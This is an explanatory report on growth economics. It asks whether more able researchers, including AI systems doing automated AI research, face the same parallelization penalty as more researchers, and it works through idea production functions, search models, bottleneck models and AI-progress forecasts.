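# Do smarter researchers face the same diminishing returns as more researchers?

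## How growth models count researchers, and what the parallelization penalty is

The parallelization penalty is a discount that economists apply to research effort when many people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them repeat others' work or get in their way. Models of economic growth represent the penalty as an exponent on the number of researchers, usually written λ (lambda) and usually set below one. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the exponent to estimate how fast AI would advance once AI systems do the research themselves. Economists introduced it for headcount, but research effort can also grow because researchers get better, and nobody has settled whether the same discount applies then.

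### The idea production function

Unlike most goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, whose code has to be written only once (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property. He treated new ideas as the output of researchers, much as cars are the output of car workers. In his equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

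Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, compared this prediction with figures from industrialized economies and found that it did not fit. Jones and Vollrath note in *Introduction to Economic Growth* that the United States grew by close to 1.8 percent a year for a century, although world research effort rose enormously over that time. Jones kept most of Romer's framework but changed the equation for ideas so that a constant number of researchers could no longer sustain a constant growth rate. Growth in his version still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the population, and with it the supply of researchers, increases. Economists call such models semi-endogenous.

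At the centre of these models stands the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the current level of technology. In the notation that AI forecasters use, it reads:

dS/dt = a·L^λ·S^(1−β)

S is the level of technology, dS/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers, and a is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers add. The difficulty exponent, β (beta), determines how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. Older texts write the last term as S^φ, where φ (phi) equals 1 − β. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, a·L^λ·S^(−β), which is what forecasters usually mean by the pace of progress. Romer's model is the special case where λ = 1 and β = 0, so the growth rate is a·L.

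### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Both exponents reduce the returns to research, and they are easy to confuse. λ concerns researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, a value AI forecasters often use, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. A hundred times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast, so each contributes, on average, about a sixth as much as before.

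Duplicated work is a bigger problem in research than in manufacturing. A firm that doubles everything in its factory can make the same product twice and sell twice the output. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Jones and Vollrath call this effect "stepping on toes", a name that others have adopted. They compare it to highway congestion, in which each driver slows the others by an amount too small to notice, but all the drivers together cause a traffic jam.

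β concerns what happens over time, however many people are at work. The standard illustration is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010. The pace stayed steady, but by Jones's account the research effort behind it had multiplied by 18 by the end of the period. He converts this into a β of about 0.2. With λ at one, a β of 0.2 means that each doubling of density takes about 15 percent more researchers than the doubling before it, and twenty such steps in a row bring the requirement close to the eighteenfold rise that he reports.

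Comparing one researcher who works for a hundred years with a hundred researchers who work for one year separates the two effects. Both arrangements use a hundred years of labour, and in both, later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, which is the effect β measures. The λ penalty applies only to the hundred who work at the same time. Leaving β aside, if λ is 0.6, they accomplish in their year roughly what the single researcher would in sixteen. The penalty can also be reversed, because cutting most of a laboratory's staff restores the productivity of those who stay, whereas no change in staffing makes the remaining discoveries easier.

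Growth theorists needed β far more than λ. If β were zero and λ were 0.6, growth would still speed up for ever as the number of researchers rose, only less steeply, and the model would still conflict with the experience of the twentieth century. In a short review of the field in *Growth*, Jones (1998) left λ out of his own model; restricting φ to less than one was enough to remove the conflict. That may be why λ remained a rough allowance for duplication, with little debate about which changes in the research workforce it should cover. The answer hardly mattered for most of the economy's history, since research effort grew largely because more people entered research.

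### Computing power for experiments

AI research uses a second ingredient besides thinking. Researchers test their ideas by training and running models, and those experiments take computing power, or compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) contains a version of the equation that includes it. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The S in this version is the level of AI software, meaning all sources of AI progress other than more computing power, such as algorithms, data and training methods. Research effort becomes a blend of labour L and compute C:

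dS/dt = a·(L^α·C^(1−α))^λ·S^(1−β)

The labour share, α (alpha), is the weight of thinking work in the blend. Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. Because α and λ multiply, the number of researchers now has an exponent of 0.3 when compute is held fixed. Doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 1.23 instead of 1.52, and having a hundred times as many multiplies it by only about four.

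Part of that loss comes from having less compute per researcher. If a laboratory hires more people without buying more chips, each person has less compute to test ideas, which would slow them down even if they never duplicated each other's work. A laboratory that doubled both its researchers and its compute would avoid the loss from α but not the stepping-on-toes loss from λ.

The formula also makes two optimistic assumptions about large numbers of researchers. The first is that more labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, however severe. The second is that doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace of research by the same proportion, however many are already at work. Forethought calls the first assumption important. Trammell disputes the second, arguing that with the tools available at any given time, a field can use only so many researchers, and adding more has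 no effect.

### Number, speed and ability

A laboratory can increase its research labour by having more researchers, researchers who think faster, or researchers with more ability, who can do what others could not or make better choices. Ability includes what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and of learning from the results.

Forethought gives the example of an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each of which thinks 30 times as fast as a human. Both the labour share and the parallelization penalty apply to the thirtyfold rise in number, so it multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Only the labour share applies to the thirtyfold rise in speed, so it multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times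 as fast.

Speed is penalized less because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast is still one researcher. She gets through a year's thinking in about twelve days without adding a colleague who might duplicate her work, although she still has to wait for her experiments. If the company's 900-fold increase in labour entered the equation as a single quantity with the exponent of 0.3, the speed-up would be about 7.7 instead of 15. Forethought's general equation applies λ to all research effort, while its worked example applies λ only to the number of researchers working in parallel. The single symbol L cannot distinguish 30 researchers thinking 30 times as fast from 900 thinking at ordinary speed.

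The AI systems in that example are exactly as able as the people they replace. Suppose instead that the number and speed of researchers stay the same, but each becomes so much more able that she would make progress ten times as fast working alone. Ignoring compute and keeping λ at 0.6, the whole field speeds up about fourfold if ability belongs inside the exponent along with headcount, and tenfold if it belongs outside.

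The parallel equivalent also measures this gap. It is the number of extra researchers of ordinary ability that would speed up progress as much as a given gain in ability. The tenfold gain in ability is equivalent to a workforce ten times as large if ability is inside the exponent, and about 46 times as large if it is outside, because the parallelization penalty means it takes that many people to make progress ten times as fast.

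Economists have usually put researchers' ability inside the term raised to the power λ, though they have seldom argued for that choice. In 2021 Jones asked whether growth in the quality of researchers could replace growth in their number, and judged it unlikely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it, education raises productivity by a fixed multiple and then stops raising it. Jones describes this as an increase in the number of "quality-adjusted workers", which counts one well-educated researcher as several ordinary ones and so applies λ to quality. The choice mattered little for his question, because a one-time gain in quality leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged whether or not λ applies to it.

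That reasoning depends on the fact that people can spend only so many years in school. AI systems don't face the same limit. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the number of researchers can grow faster than any university could train them. Each new system may also be more capable than the last. Trammell lists making AI systems more intelligent as a separate way to accelerate research from having more of them, and he expects AI systems to improve their research taste much faster than humans can.

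The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Forethought cites, guesses that a millionfold increase in effective compute might let a company run 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and each significantly more able. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. It had been growing about tenfold a year when Forethought published in 2025, so a millionfold increase would take six years at that rate. Under Forethought's exponents, the thousandfold rise in copies would multiply the pace of software progress by about eight, and the fourfold rise in speed would double it again, for a factor of 16. The gain in ability has no agreed exponent, and Forethought describes it only by saying that the gap between such a system and the best human experts would be about three times the gap between those experts and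 a median one. Depending on how ability is treated, that gain either adds modestly to the factor of 16 or far exceeds it.

Researchers have gathered little evidence on this question. Trammell observes that even the limits on adding more AI researchers have barely been studied. This report starts with theory, because the reasons extra researchers add less and less indicate which of those losses a more able researcher would avoid, and because the algebra shows how much depends on where ability enters the equation. It then covers growth and innovation statistics, which span the longest period, though in most of them the number and quality of researchers rise together. It next covers AI researchers' own judgements of what better colleagues or more colleagues would add, followed by experiments that compare many copies of an AI system with a better system. The forecasting models come last because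 they draw on all the rest. The two main ones, from Forethought and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treat ability differently.

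## Why extra researchers add less and less, and which causes ability avoids

The exponent λ combines several different losses. Extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating, or be unable to speed up steps that must come in order. They may be less able than existing researchers. They may also compete for the same experiments, or speed up some research tasks while others stay slow. More able researchers avoid some of these losses entirely and others hardly at all. Which losses they avoid depends largely on what makes them more able. They may get more work done, waste less time on bad ideas, or have ideas that would never occur to their colleagues.

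### Duplicated work

A hypothetical model illustrates duplication. Suppose there are 100 possible approaches to a problem, and each of N researchers tries q of them at random, without knowing what the others have chosen. Each researcher misses any particular approach with probability 1 − q/100, so all N miss it with probability (1 − q/100)^N. On average, the group covers 100(1 − (1 − q/100)^N) approaches.

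| Researchers (N) | Approaches each tries (q) | Total attempts | Different approaches covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 63 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 87 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 87 |

One researcher who makes all 100 attempts covers all 100 approaches, because she remembers what she has already tried. Ten researchers who make ten attempts each cover only 65 approaches, and 100 researchers who make one attempt each cover 63. Most of the loss comes from adding the second researcher, since two researchers who make 50 attempts each cover 75.

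Now suppose that greater ability means making more attempts. A lone researcher who makes two attempts instead of one doubles what she covers. If everyone in a group of 100 does the same, coverage rises from 63 to 87, almost the same gain as hiring another 100 people. This kind of ability therefore avoids diminishing returns for a lone researcher, but hardly at all for a large group whose members do not coordinate.

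Better judgement has much the same diminishing returns as a larger headcount. Suppose that ten of the 100 approaches would succeed, and that an abler researcher can rule out 80 of the failures. Her single attempt has a one in two chance of success, compared with one in ten for an ordinary researcher, so she is five times as productive on her own. But 100 ordinary researchers find 6.3 of the ten successes on average, and 100 abler ones find 9.9, which is only 1.6 times as many. A group of 500 ordinary researchers would also find 9.9, so in this example fivefold judgement is worth the same as a fivefold headcount.

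The result changes if abler researchers can think of approaches that the others cannot. If they know of 200 approaches instead of 100, then 100 such researchers making one attempt each cover 79 approaches, because they are less likely to try the same one. More importantly, with more attempts they can cover more than 100, which no number of ordinary researchers could do.

### Copies of the same AI system

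In the model, researchers choose approaches independently, which is an optimistic assumption for copies of one AI system. Suppose that all the copies choose from the same 20 of the 100 approaches, although these are no more promising than the other 80. A hundred copies with one attempt each would then cover 20 approaches instead of 63, and ten thousand copies would cover no more.

One way to describe this is by the number of independent researchers the copies are worth. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) used a similar measure in an experiment where AI agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with limited capacity. The measure equals the number of agents if their choices are uncorrelated, and one if their choices are perfectly correlated. A standard statistical formula gives N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.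 With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent researchers, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. The formula is exact for averages, such as pooled forecasts, but only a rough guide to how well a group searches.

Trammell similarly argues that even if every copy of an AI system were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This correlation makes a better system more valuable relative to more copies. If all copies make exactly the same choices, doubling their number adds nothing, but doubling the number of approaches each can try doubles the number they cover.

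AI copies may duplicate less work than people do. A program can give each copy a different part of the list, so that 100 copies cover all 100 approaches. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. He also thinks developers could eventually make AI teams think in more varied ways than human teams, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

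The evidence on whether variety improves results is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025), a test of AI agents on machine learning research, found that agents using the same underlying model tended to do better when they explored more varied solutions. *FML-bench* (2026), a follow-up with 324 runs, found almost no correlation between how distinct an agent's exploration was and how well it did. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) tested whether communication affected AI agents searching for scientific laws by reducing the number of distinct candidates, and the data did not support this explanation. Correlated choices could plausibly make the penalty larger for AI copies, but these results don't establish by how much.

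### Coordination costs

Dividing up a list of approaches prevents duplication, but somebody has to draw up the list, and everyone has to keep track of what the others have found. This coordination work grows faster than the group does. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. In Trammell's account, a large group of AI researchers would have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and combine the work at the end.

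If one very able researcher can replace a team of ten, the work no longer requires any coordination within the team. Breadth of knowledge is especially useful for replacing a team. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes the "burden of knowledge": as humanity learns more, each person can know only a shrinking share of it, so researchers specialise ever more narrowly. (He is a different economist from the Charles Jones who developed the growth models.) An AI system that knew several specialities well could do work that now has to pass between several experts.

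If instead a team of 100 stays the same size and everyone becomes ten times as productive, there are still 4,950 pairs, but each member has ten times as many of their colleagues' results to read. If they also become ten times as good at explaining, reading and combining results, coordination takes the same share of their time as before, and the team produces ten times as much. If they improve only at producing results, coordination takes up more of their time and the extra results pile up.

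Better organisation can also reduce these losses without any gain in ability. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), AI agents working in parallel helped each other through targeted communication. On one of two sets of test tasks, they reused each other's discoveries without all following the same path. Improvements like this make extra copies more useful, which narrows the gap between having more researchers and having better ones.

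### Steps that must come in order

Some research takes time however many people work on it, because one step depends on the result of another. Trammell gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, since they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

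Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with a week of thinking and three weeks of running, so it takes 40 weeks. Extra researchers can shorten it only by starting some experiments before they know whether they will need them. If each result could lead to any of ten follow-up experiments, doing two rounds at once means running 11 experiments instead of two, and doing three at once means running 111. Researchers who think much faster can save up to ten weeks, but the experiments still take 30.

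A more able researcher might need fewer rounds. She might see that an experiment will fail without running it, or guess correctly which follow-up will be needed and start it early. If this halves the number of rounds, the project takes 20 weeks. A group of ordinary researchers could match her only by running every likely follow-up in advance, which gets expensive quickly. Ability therefore avoids this cause better than most, though not completely. Training an AI model includes computations that must wait for earlier ones, and good judgement about which model to train does not make the training faster. Trammell thinks only technological advances, such as faster chips, would shorten it, which is one reason he places a ceiling on how much parallel work a field can absorb.

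### Recruits of falling ability

A laboratory usually tries to hire the best people first, so the researchers it adds later may be weaker. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff, and the new researchers are half as productive as the existing ones. If nobody duplicates work or gets in anyone's way, output rises by 50 percent. Someone who looked only at headcount would estimate λ at about 0.58, because 2^0.58 is about 1.5. That is very close to the 0.6 forecasters usually use, but here the diminishing returns come entirely from hiring weaker researchers.

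Any part of the historical λ that comes from weaker recruits measures a fall in ability, so it makes no sense to apply it to a rise in ability. It shouldn't apply to copies of an AI system either, since the thousandth copy is as able as the first. If weak recruits account for much of the historical penalty, forecasters who apply λ from human data to AI systems are underestimating what both more copies and better systems would add. How much weaker later recruits have been has to be estimated from historical statistics.

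### Competition for the same experiments

The labour share α already accounts for limited computing power, but in practice the loss it causes is hard to distinguish from the losses that λ measures, because both reduce progress per researcher.

Suppose that a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, that one proposal in twenty leads to an improvement, and that nobody can tell in advance which one. The laboratory then gets about five improvements a month, whether it has 100 researchers or 1,000. If abler researchers make proposals that succeed one time in ten, it gets about ten. Better judgement is therefore worth far more here than in the duplication model, where it was worth no more than extra headcount. In that model, 100 abler researchers found as many successes as 500 ordinary ones, but with 100 attempts instead of 500, and that saving matters when each attempt is an expensive experiment.

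AI researchers seem to share this view. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, they expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck, but the report concludes that AI labour could probably extract significantly more insight from it through better experimental design, research directions and priorities. *PrimeScientist* (2026) provides a small piece of experimental evidence. It compares an automated research system of the same name, which allocates its effort strategically, with another called AutoResearch. On five of six tasks, PrimeScientist reached 90 percent of AutoResearch's best score in fewer attempts than AutoResearch needed to reach 90 percent of PrimeScientist's. On one task, PrimeScientist improved to about 0.89 after AutoResearch levelled off at 0.73, though that comparison rests on a single run of each. The gain came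 from a better procedure for choosing what to try, which is only part of research ability.

Judgement can't raise the success rate above 100 percent, so its benefits are limited too. Extra researchers can still help such a laboratory if it can compare proposals before running them, because more researchers produce more proposals, and the best of a larger number is likely to be better.

### When only the best idea counts

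Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) models research as a search in which researchers draw at random from a range of possible techniques, and the best ones found so far make up the technological frontier. In a simple version, each of N researchers comes up with one improvement a month, the laboratory adopts the largest, and everyone starts from there the next month. Monthly progress is then, on average, the size of the largest of N draws.

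How quickly the average best of N draws grows with N depends on how rare large improvements are. If the draws follow an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become very rare, the average best draw is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N times the average draw. This multiple is 2.93 for ten researchers and 3.60 for twenty, so doubling the staff adds about 23 percent. If the researchers instead become more able, so that each draw is twice as large on average, the pace doubles. To double it by hiring, a laboratory of ten would have to grow to nearly 200, and one of 100 to about 18,000.

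Extra researchers are worth more when very large improvements are more common. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−k), where a smaller k means more frequent large values. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the best of N draws then grows as N^(1/k), but only as the logarithm of N when the draws are exponential. With k = 2, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.41, so λ is 0.5. Doubling researchers' quality, and so the size of every draw, still doubles the pace, which is as much as quadrupling their number would achieve. This holds for a laboratory of any size, unlike in the exponential case.

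In both versions ability avoids the penalty, but this follows from the assumption that ability makes every draw larger. Ability might instead help researchers avoid bad draws. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof remarking that most possible combinations of ideas must be "like chicken ice cream". If nine draws in ten are bad, and an able researcher can recognise them without trying them, she gets through ten times as many worthwhile draws as an ordinary researcher. With k = 2, a laboratory full of people like her progresses about 3.2 times as fast, the same gain as from hiring ten times as many ordinary researchers.

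Kortum's own model differs from this simple version in a way that matters for λ. An earlier draft, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), assumes that new ideas do not build on old ones. Researchers always draw from the same distribution, and an idea is useful only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. After 100 ideas, the next one has a one in 100 chance of doing so, whatever the distribution. Ideas also arrive one at a time, so ten researchers working for a year find techniques as good as one researcher working for ten years. Progress slows because of how much searching people have already done, regardless of how many search at the same time. In the idea production function, λ therefore equals one, and the difficulty exponent β, which here equals k, accounts for the entire slowdown.

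When k = 2, doubling researchers' quality still has the same effect as quadrupling their number, but now either change quadruples the pace of progress. After 100 ordinary ideas, the next idea from a researcher whose draws are twice as good has about a 4% chance of beating them all.

In Kortum's model, doubling quality is equivalent to multiplying the number of researchers by 2^k. According to Kortum's draft, econometric estimates of how productivity responds to the stock of past research are generally below 0.1, which in his model means a k above ten. At k = 10, making every draw 10 percent better is equivalent to having 2.6 times as many researchers. Forethought's β of 0.25 for AI software, read the same way, gives a k of 0.25, so doubling quality is equivalent to having only 19 percent more researchers. The two figures do not really conflict, because a doubling of AI software is far more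 common than a doubling of industrial productivity. But they show that the number of extra researchers that matches a given gain in quality in one field cannot be carried over to another, even when the same model fits both.

### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

Research consists of many tasks, and improving some may not help much if others stay slow. Benjamin Jones builds his model of AI in research around this problem. In his central example, overall progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output on each task, an average in which the lowest values count most. Amdahl's law in computer science uses the same average to calculate the speed of a whole system from the speeds of its parts.

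About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines became infinitely good at all the tasks this money now pays for, while people kept doing the rest, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. It would be 1.5 times as fast because the machine tasks would no longer hold up research, and 1.5 times as fast again because laboratories could spend the money they saved on the remaining tasks. If AI performed only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still needed equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, infinite intelligence would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

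In Jones's equations, making a machine twice as good at a task has the same effect as halving its cost, so better machines and more machines run into the same limit. The limit rises when machines become able to do tasks that only people could do before. If infinitely capable AI systems took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could be up to four times as fast, and if they took over 90 percent, up to 225 times as fast.

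The weight these numbers deserve depends on whether bottlenecks in research are really this strong. Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that the harmonic mean was about right for the typical one. But that study compared teams of different people and did not involve machines. He also points out that his computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He accepts, though, that extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design.

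AI research falls between these cases because it is mostly thinking but also needs experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that research output tends to rise by less than AI speeds up human tasks, since labour accounts for only part of the work. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, applies a task model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He separates two ways AI systems improve. Better efficiency means the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, which is like having more AI researchers. Better capability means AI can do a larger share of the tasks. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so his results concern only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

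His formula lets us compare the two. Suppose that AI systems supply nine times as much research labour as the human staff but can do only half of the tasks. With the bottleneck strength he uses, which is a little weaker than the harmonic mean implies, research output is about 4.2 times what the humans would produce alone. Doubling the AI labour raises this to only 4.7 times, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 5.9. If the AI systems instead learn to do three quarters of the tasks, output rises to 8.4 times the human level with no extra AI labour. But gains in capability stop helping once the systems can do 90 percent of the tasks, because the same AI labour then has to cover more tasks. Output stays at ten times the human level until AI labour increases.

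Tadepalli still applies λ to total research output after combining all the tasks, so if λ is 0.6, a gain in capability that doubles research output makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. In his model, greater capability avoids the bottleneck that stops extra copies from helping, but duplicated work reduces its benefit.

### The case for each side

One argument for applying diminishing returns to ability is that very able people duplicate each other's work too. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Good judgement may increase duplication, since people who are good at spotting the most promising problem will tend to choose the same one. In a large field, making more attempts and filtering ideas better both add roughly as much as extra people would, and these probably make up much of what employers see as a researcher's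 productivity. Getting better at tasks that no longer limit progress adds little, however large the improvement. On this view, it is reasonable to count an able researcher as several ordinary ones and discount the total for diminishing returns.

Tadepalli argues for the other side using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If researchers differ only in how many ordinary researchers they are worth, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Several causes of the penalty also come from adding people, so raising ability largely avoids them. Making existing researchers more able does not require hiring weaker recruits or coordinating with more colleagues, and more able researchers may need fewer rounds of experiments and can get more out of each one.

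The example of Radford is better evidence that ordinary people can't always replace an exceptional one than that ability escapes diminishing returns. There may not be enough students to match him, but a researcher slightly better than her colleagues could still be worth one and a half of them. Radford is also valuable to a laboratory partly because few of his colleagues would have had his ideas anyway. By contrast, when a company releases a better AI system, every copy improves, and ideas that were out of reach become available to all of them at once. In the duplication model, better judgement made a lone researcher five times as productive but helped a group of 100 find only 1.6 times as many successes.

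Estimates based on star researchers may therefore overstate what a general rise in ability would add, but they could also understate it. People nearly as good as today's best researchers have already found many of the ideas those researchers could find. A system more able than any human would be the first to look for the ideas that only it could find, so the easiest of those would still be undiscovered.

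## Four ways to write ability into the research equation

Whether ability escapes the parallelization penalty depends on where it enters the idea production function. Let h be the ability of a field's researchers, with h = 1 for its current researchers. For now, h = 2 means that each researcher, working alone, would make progress twice as fast as a current one. Economists and forecasters can combine h with the number of researchers, L, in four main ways. The table below leaves out computing power and sets λ at 0.6.

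| Where ability goes | Research term | Pace when ability doubles | Parallel equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the exponent | (h·L)^λ | 1.52 times as fast | 2 times as many researchers |
| Outside the exponent | h·L^λ | 2 times as fast | 3.2 times as many |
| With an exponent of its own | h^μ·L^λ | 2^μ times as fast | 2^(μ/λ) times as many |
| With a ceiling P on useful parallel work | min(L, P)^λ, with h inside, outside or in P | Depends on where h goes | Possibly no number is enough |

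### Ability inside the exponent

Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, included ability explicitly. In his model, the flow of new ideas depends on H^λ, where H is the world's research effort. H is the number of researchers in each country multiplied by h^θ, summed across countries. The variable h is human capital per person, which rises with years of schooling, and θ determines how much that schooling matters for research. For a single country with L researchers, the research term is (h^θ·L)^λ, so ability has an exponent of θλ.

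In Jones's equation, whether smarter researchers face the same diminishing returns as more researchers depends on θ. If θ is one, they do, and a researcher with twice the human capital counts as two people. If θ is 1/λ, which is 1.67 when λ is 0.6, the two exponents cancel and doubling ability doubles the pace of research.

He did not have to choose between them because, when he measured research effort, he assumed that the quality of researchers had stayed constant, which amounts to setting θ to zero. He thought this reasonable because researchers need a certain level of education to get the job, so better schooling for the whole population need not make them better.

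A different choice would hardly have changed Jones's results. Average schooling among American adults rose from about 8.5 years in 1950 to 12.5 in 1993, and he assumes each year raises a worker's productivity by 7 percent. The same four-year gain among researchers would have raised their human capital by about a third. That would have made progress 18 percent faster with ability inside an exponent of 0.6, or 32 percent faster with ability outside it. Over the same period, the number of researchers in the five rich countries he counts rose about eightfold, enough to make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

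Jones could not estimate λ reliably from these data either. American productivity figures gave an estimate of 4.5, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 23 times as fast. He judged this implausible, attributed it to measurement error and business cycles, and instead tried λ at 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The choice made little difference to the fit. His equation explained 15 percent of the variation in productivity growth with λ at 1 and 12 percent with λ at 1/4.

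The long-run trends do constrain the ratio of λ to the difficulty exponent β, for which Jones considered values between 0.05 and 0.33. That ratio is enough to project growth if research effort keeps rising as it has in the past, by adding people. Calculating what abler people would add requires λ itself.

Putting ability inside the exponent also implies that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford. Tadepalli rejects this for AI research as a whole, but he lets quantity replace quality within individual tasks. If a new model writes better code for the same money, he treats the improvement as if the company could run more copies of the old model. He concedes that his criticism still applies here, but finds the assumption easier to accept for one task than for a whole research programme.

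How well more researchers can substitute for smarter ones probably depends on the task. Ten mediocre attempts can replace one good one if a quick test shows whether a piece of code works, but they don't help much if recognising a good research plan takes as much skill as writing one. Forethought's forecast relies on this kind of substitution because it converts smarter AI into extra copies.

### Ability outside the exponent

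Suppose a field replaces all L of its researchers with people h times as able, and ability is outside the exponent. Research then goes h times as fast. To match this pace with ordinary researchers, the field would need L′ of them, where L′^λ = h·L^λ, so L′ = h^(1/λ)·L. The parallel equivalent is therefore h^(1/λ). If λ is 0.6, a researcher who is twice as able is worth about 3.2 ordinary ones, and if λ is 0.5, she is worth four.

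| Gain in ability | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Twofold | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Tenfold | 18 | 46 | 100 | about 2,200 |

If ability were inside the exponent, every column would show just the gains themselves, 1.1, 2 and 10. The two forms give nearly the same answer for a 10 percent gain, but for a tenfold gain their answers can differ by a factor of hundreds. The numbers on the right of the table are large because a lower λ makes adding ordinary researchers less effective, so it takes more of them to match the same gain in ability, even though able researchers achieve no more than before.

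The parallel equivalent is also the limit on how much more computing power per copy a gain in ability can justify. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of chips, and a new system is twice as able as the old one but takes three times as much computing power to run. The company can then run only a third as many copies. Switching to the new system slows research by about 22 percent if ability is inside the exponent, and speeds it up by about 3 percent if ability is outside. The new system is worth running if each copy takes less than twice as much computing power as before in the first case, or less than 3.2 times as much in the second.

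The form also changes what past progress implies about AI systems that improve themselves. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown by 0.92 log units a year, while the research staff of AI companies has grown by 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives returns to software research of 1.07, just above the level at which progress speeds up when AI improves AI. He doesn't need a value for λ, because the historical ratio already includes the diminishing returns from adding researchers. But if each doubling of efficiency doubled the ability of AI researchers instead of their number, and ability didn't face those diminishing returns, the same history would imply higher returns. With λ at 0.6, they would be 1.07/0.6, or about 1.8.

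All of this assumes everyone in the field improves at once. When researchers differ in ability, h has to describe the whole group, and the simplest choice is the average. Replacing one member of a team of 100 with someone twice as able then raises average ability, and so the pace, by 1 percent. Getting the same gain by adding ordinary researchers would take about 1.7 of them, or exactly one if ability were inside the exponent.

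If the equation uses average ability, a weak recruit can slow the group down by lowering the average more than the extra headcount helps. With λ at 0.6, this happens when the recruit is less than 40 percent as able as the existing average. That could be realistic for a laboratory where senior people have to supervise everyone, but it is harder to believe for a whole field, where good researchers can ignore bad papers. The problem does not arise for identical copies of one AI system, and the AI Futures Project keeps research judgement outside the penalty in its forecast.

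### An exponent of its own

Both forms are special cases of h^μ·L^λ, where μ (mu) is the exponent on ability. Ability is inside the penalty when μ equals λ and outside it when μ equals one, but μ need not take either value or even lie between them. In Kortum's search model, where h is the size of the improvements that researchers find, μ equals k, which came out above ten for industrial productivity and at 0.25 for AI software.

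Such a wide range is possible because ability has no natural unit. People can agree on how to count researchers, but not on what makes one researcher twice as able as another. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and a laboratory replaces its 100 researchers with 100 better ones, which makes progress 1.52 times as fast. Three managers could agree on everything that happened and still get different values of μ, because they measure ability differently. The first says the new researchers are twice as able, because it would have taken 200 of the old ones to go this fast, so μ is 0.6. The second says they are 1.52 times as able, because the laboratory makes 1.52 times as much progress, so μ is 1. The third finds that each new researcher, working alone, would get three times as much done as an old one, so he calls them three times as able, and μ is about 0.38.

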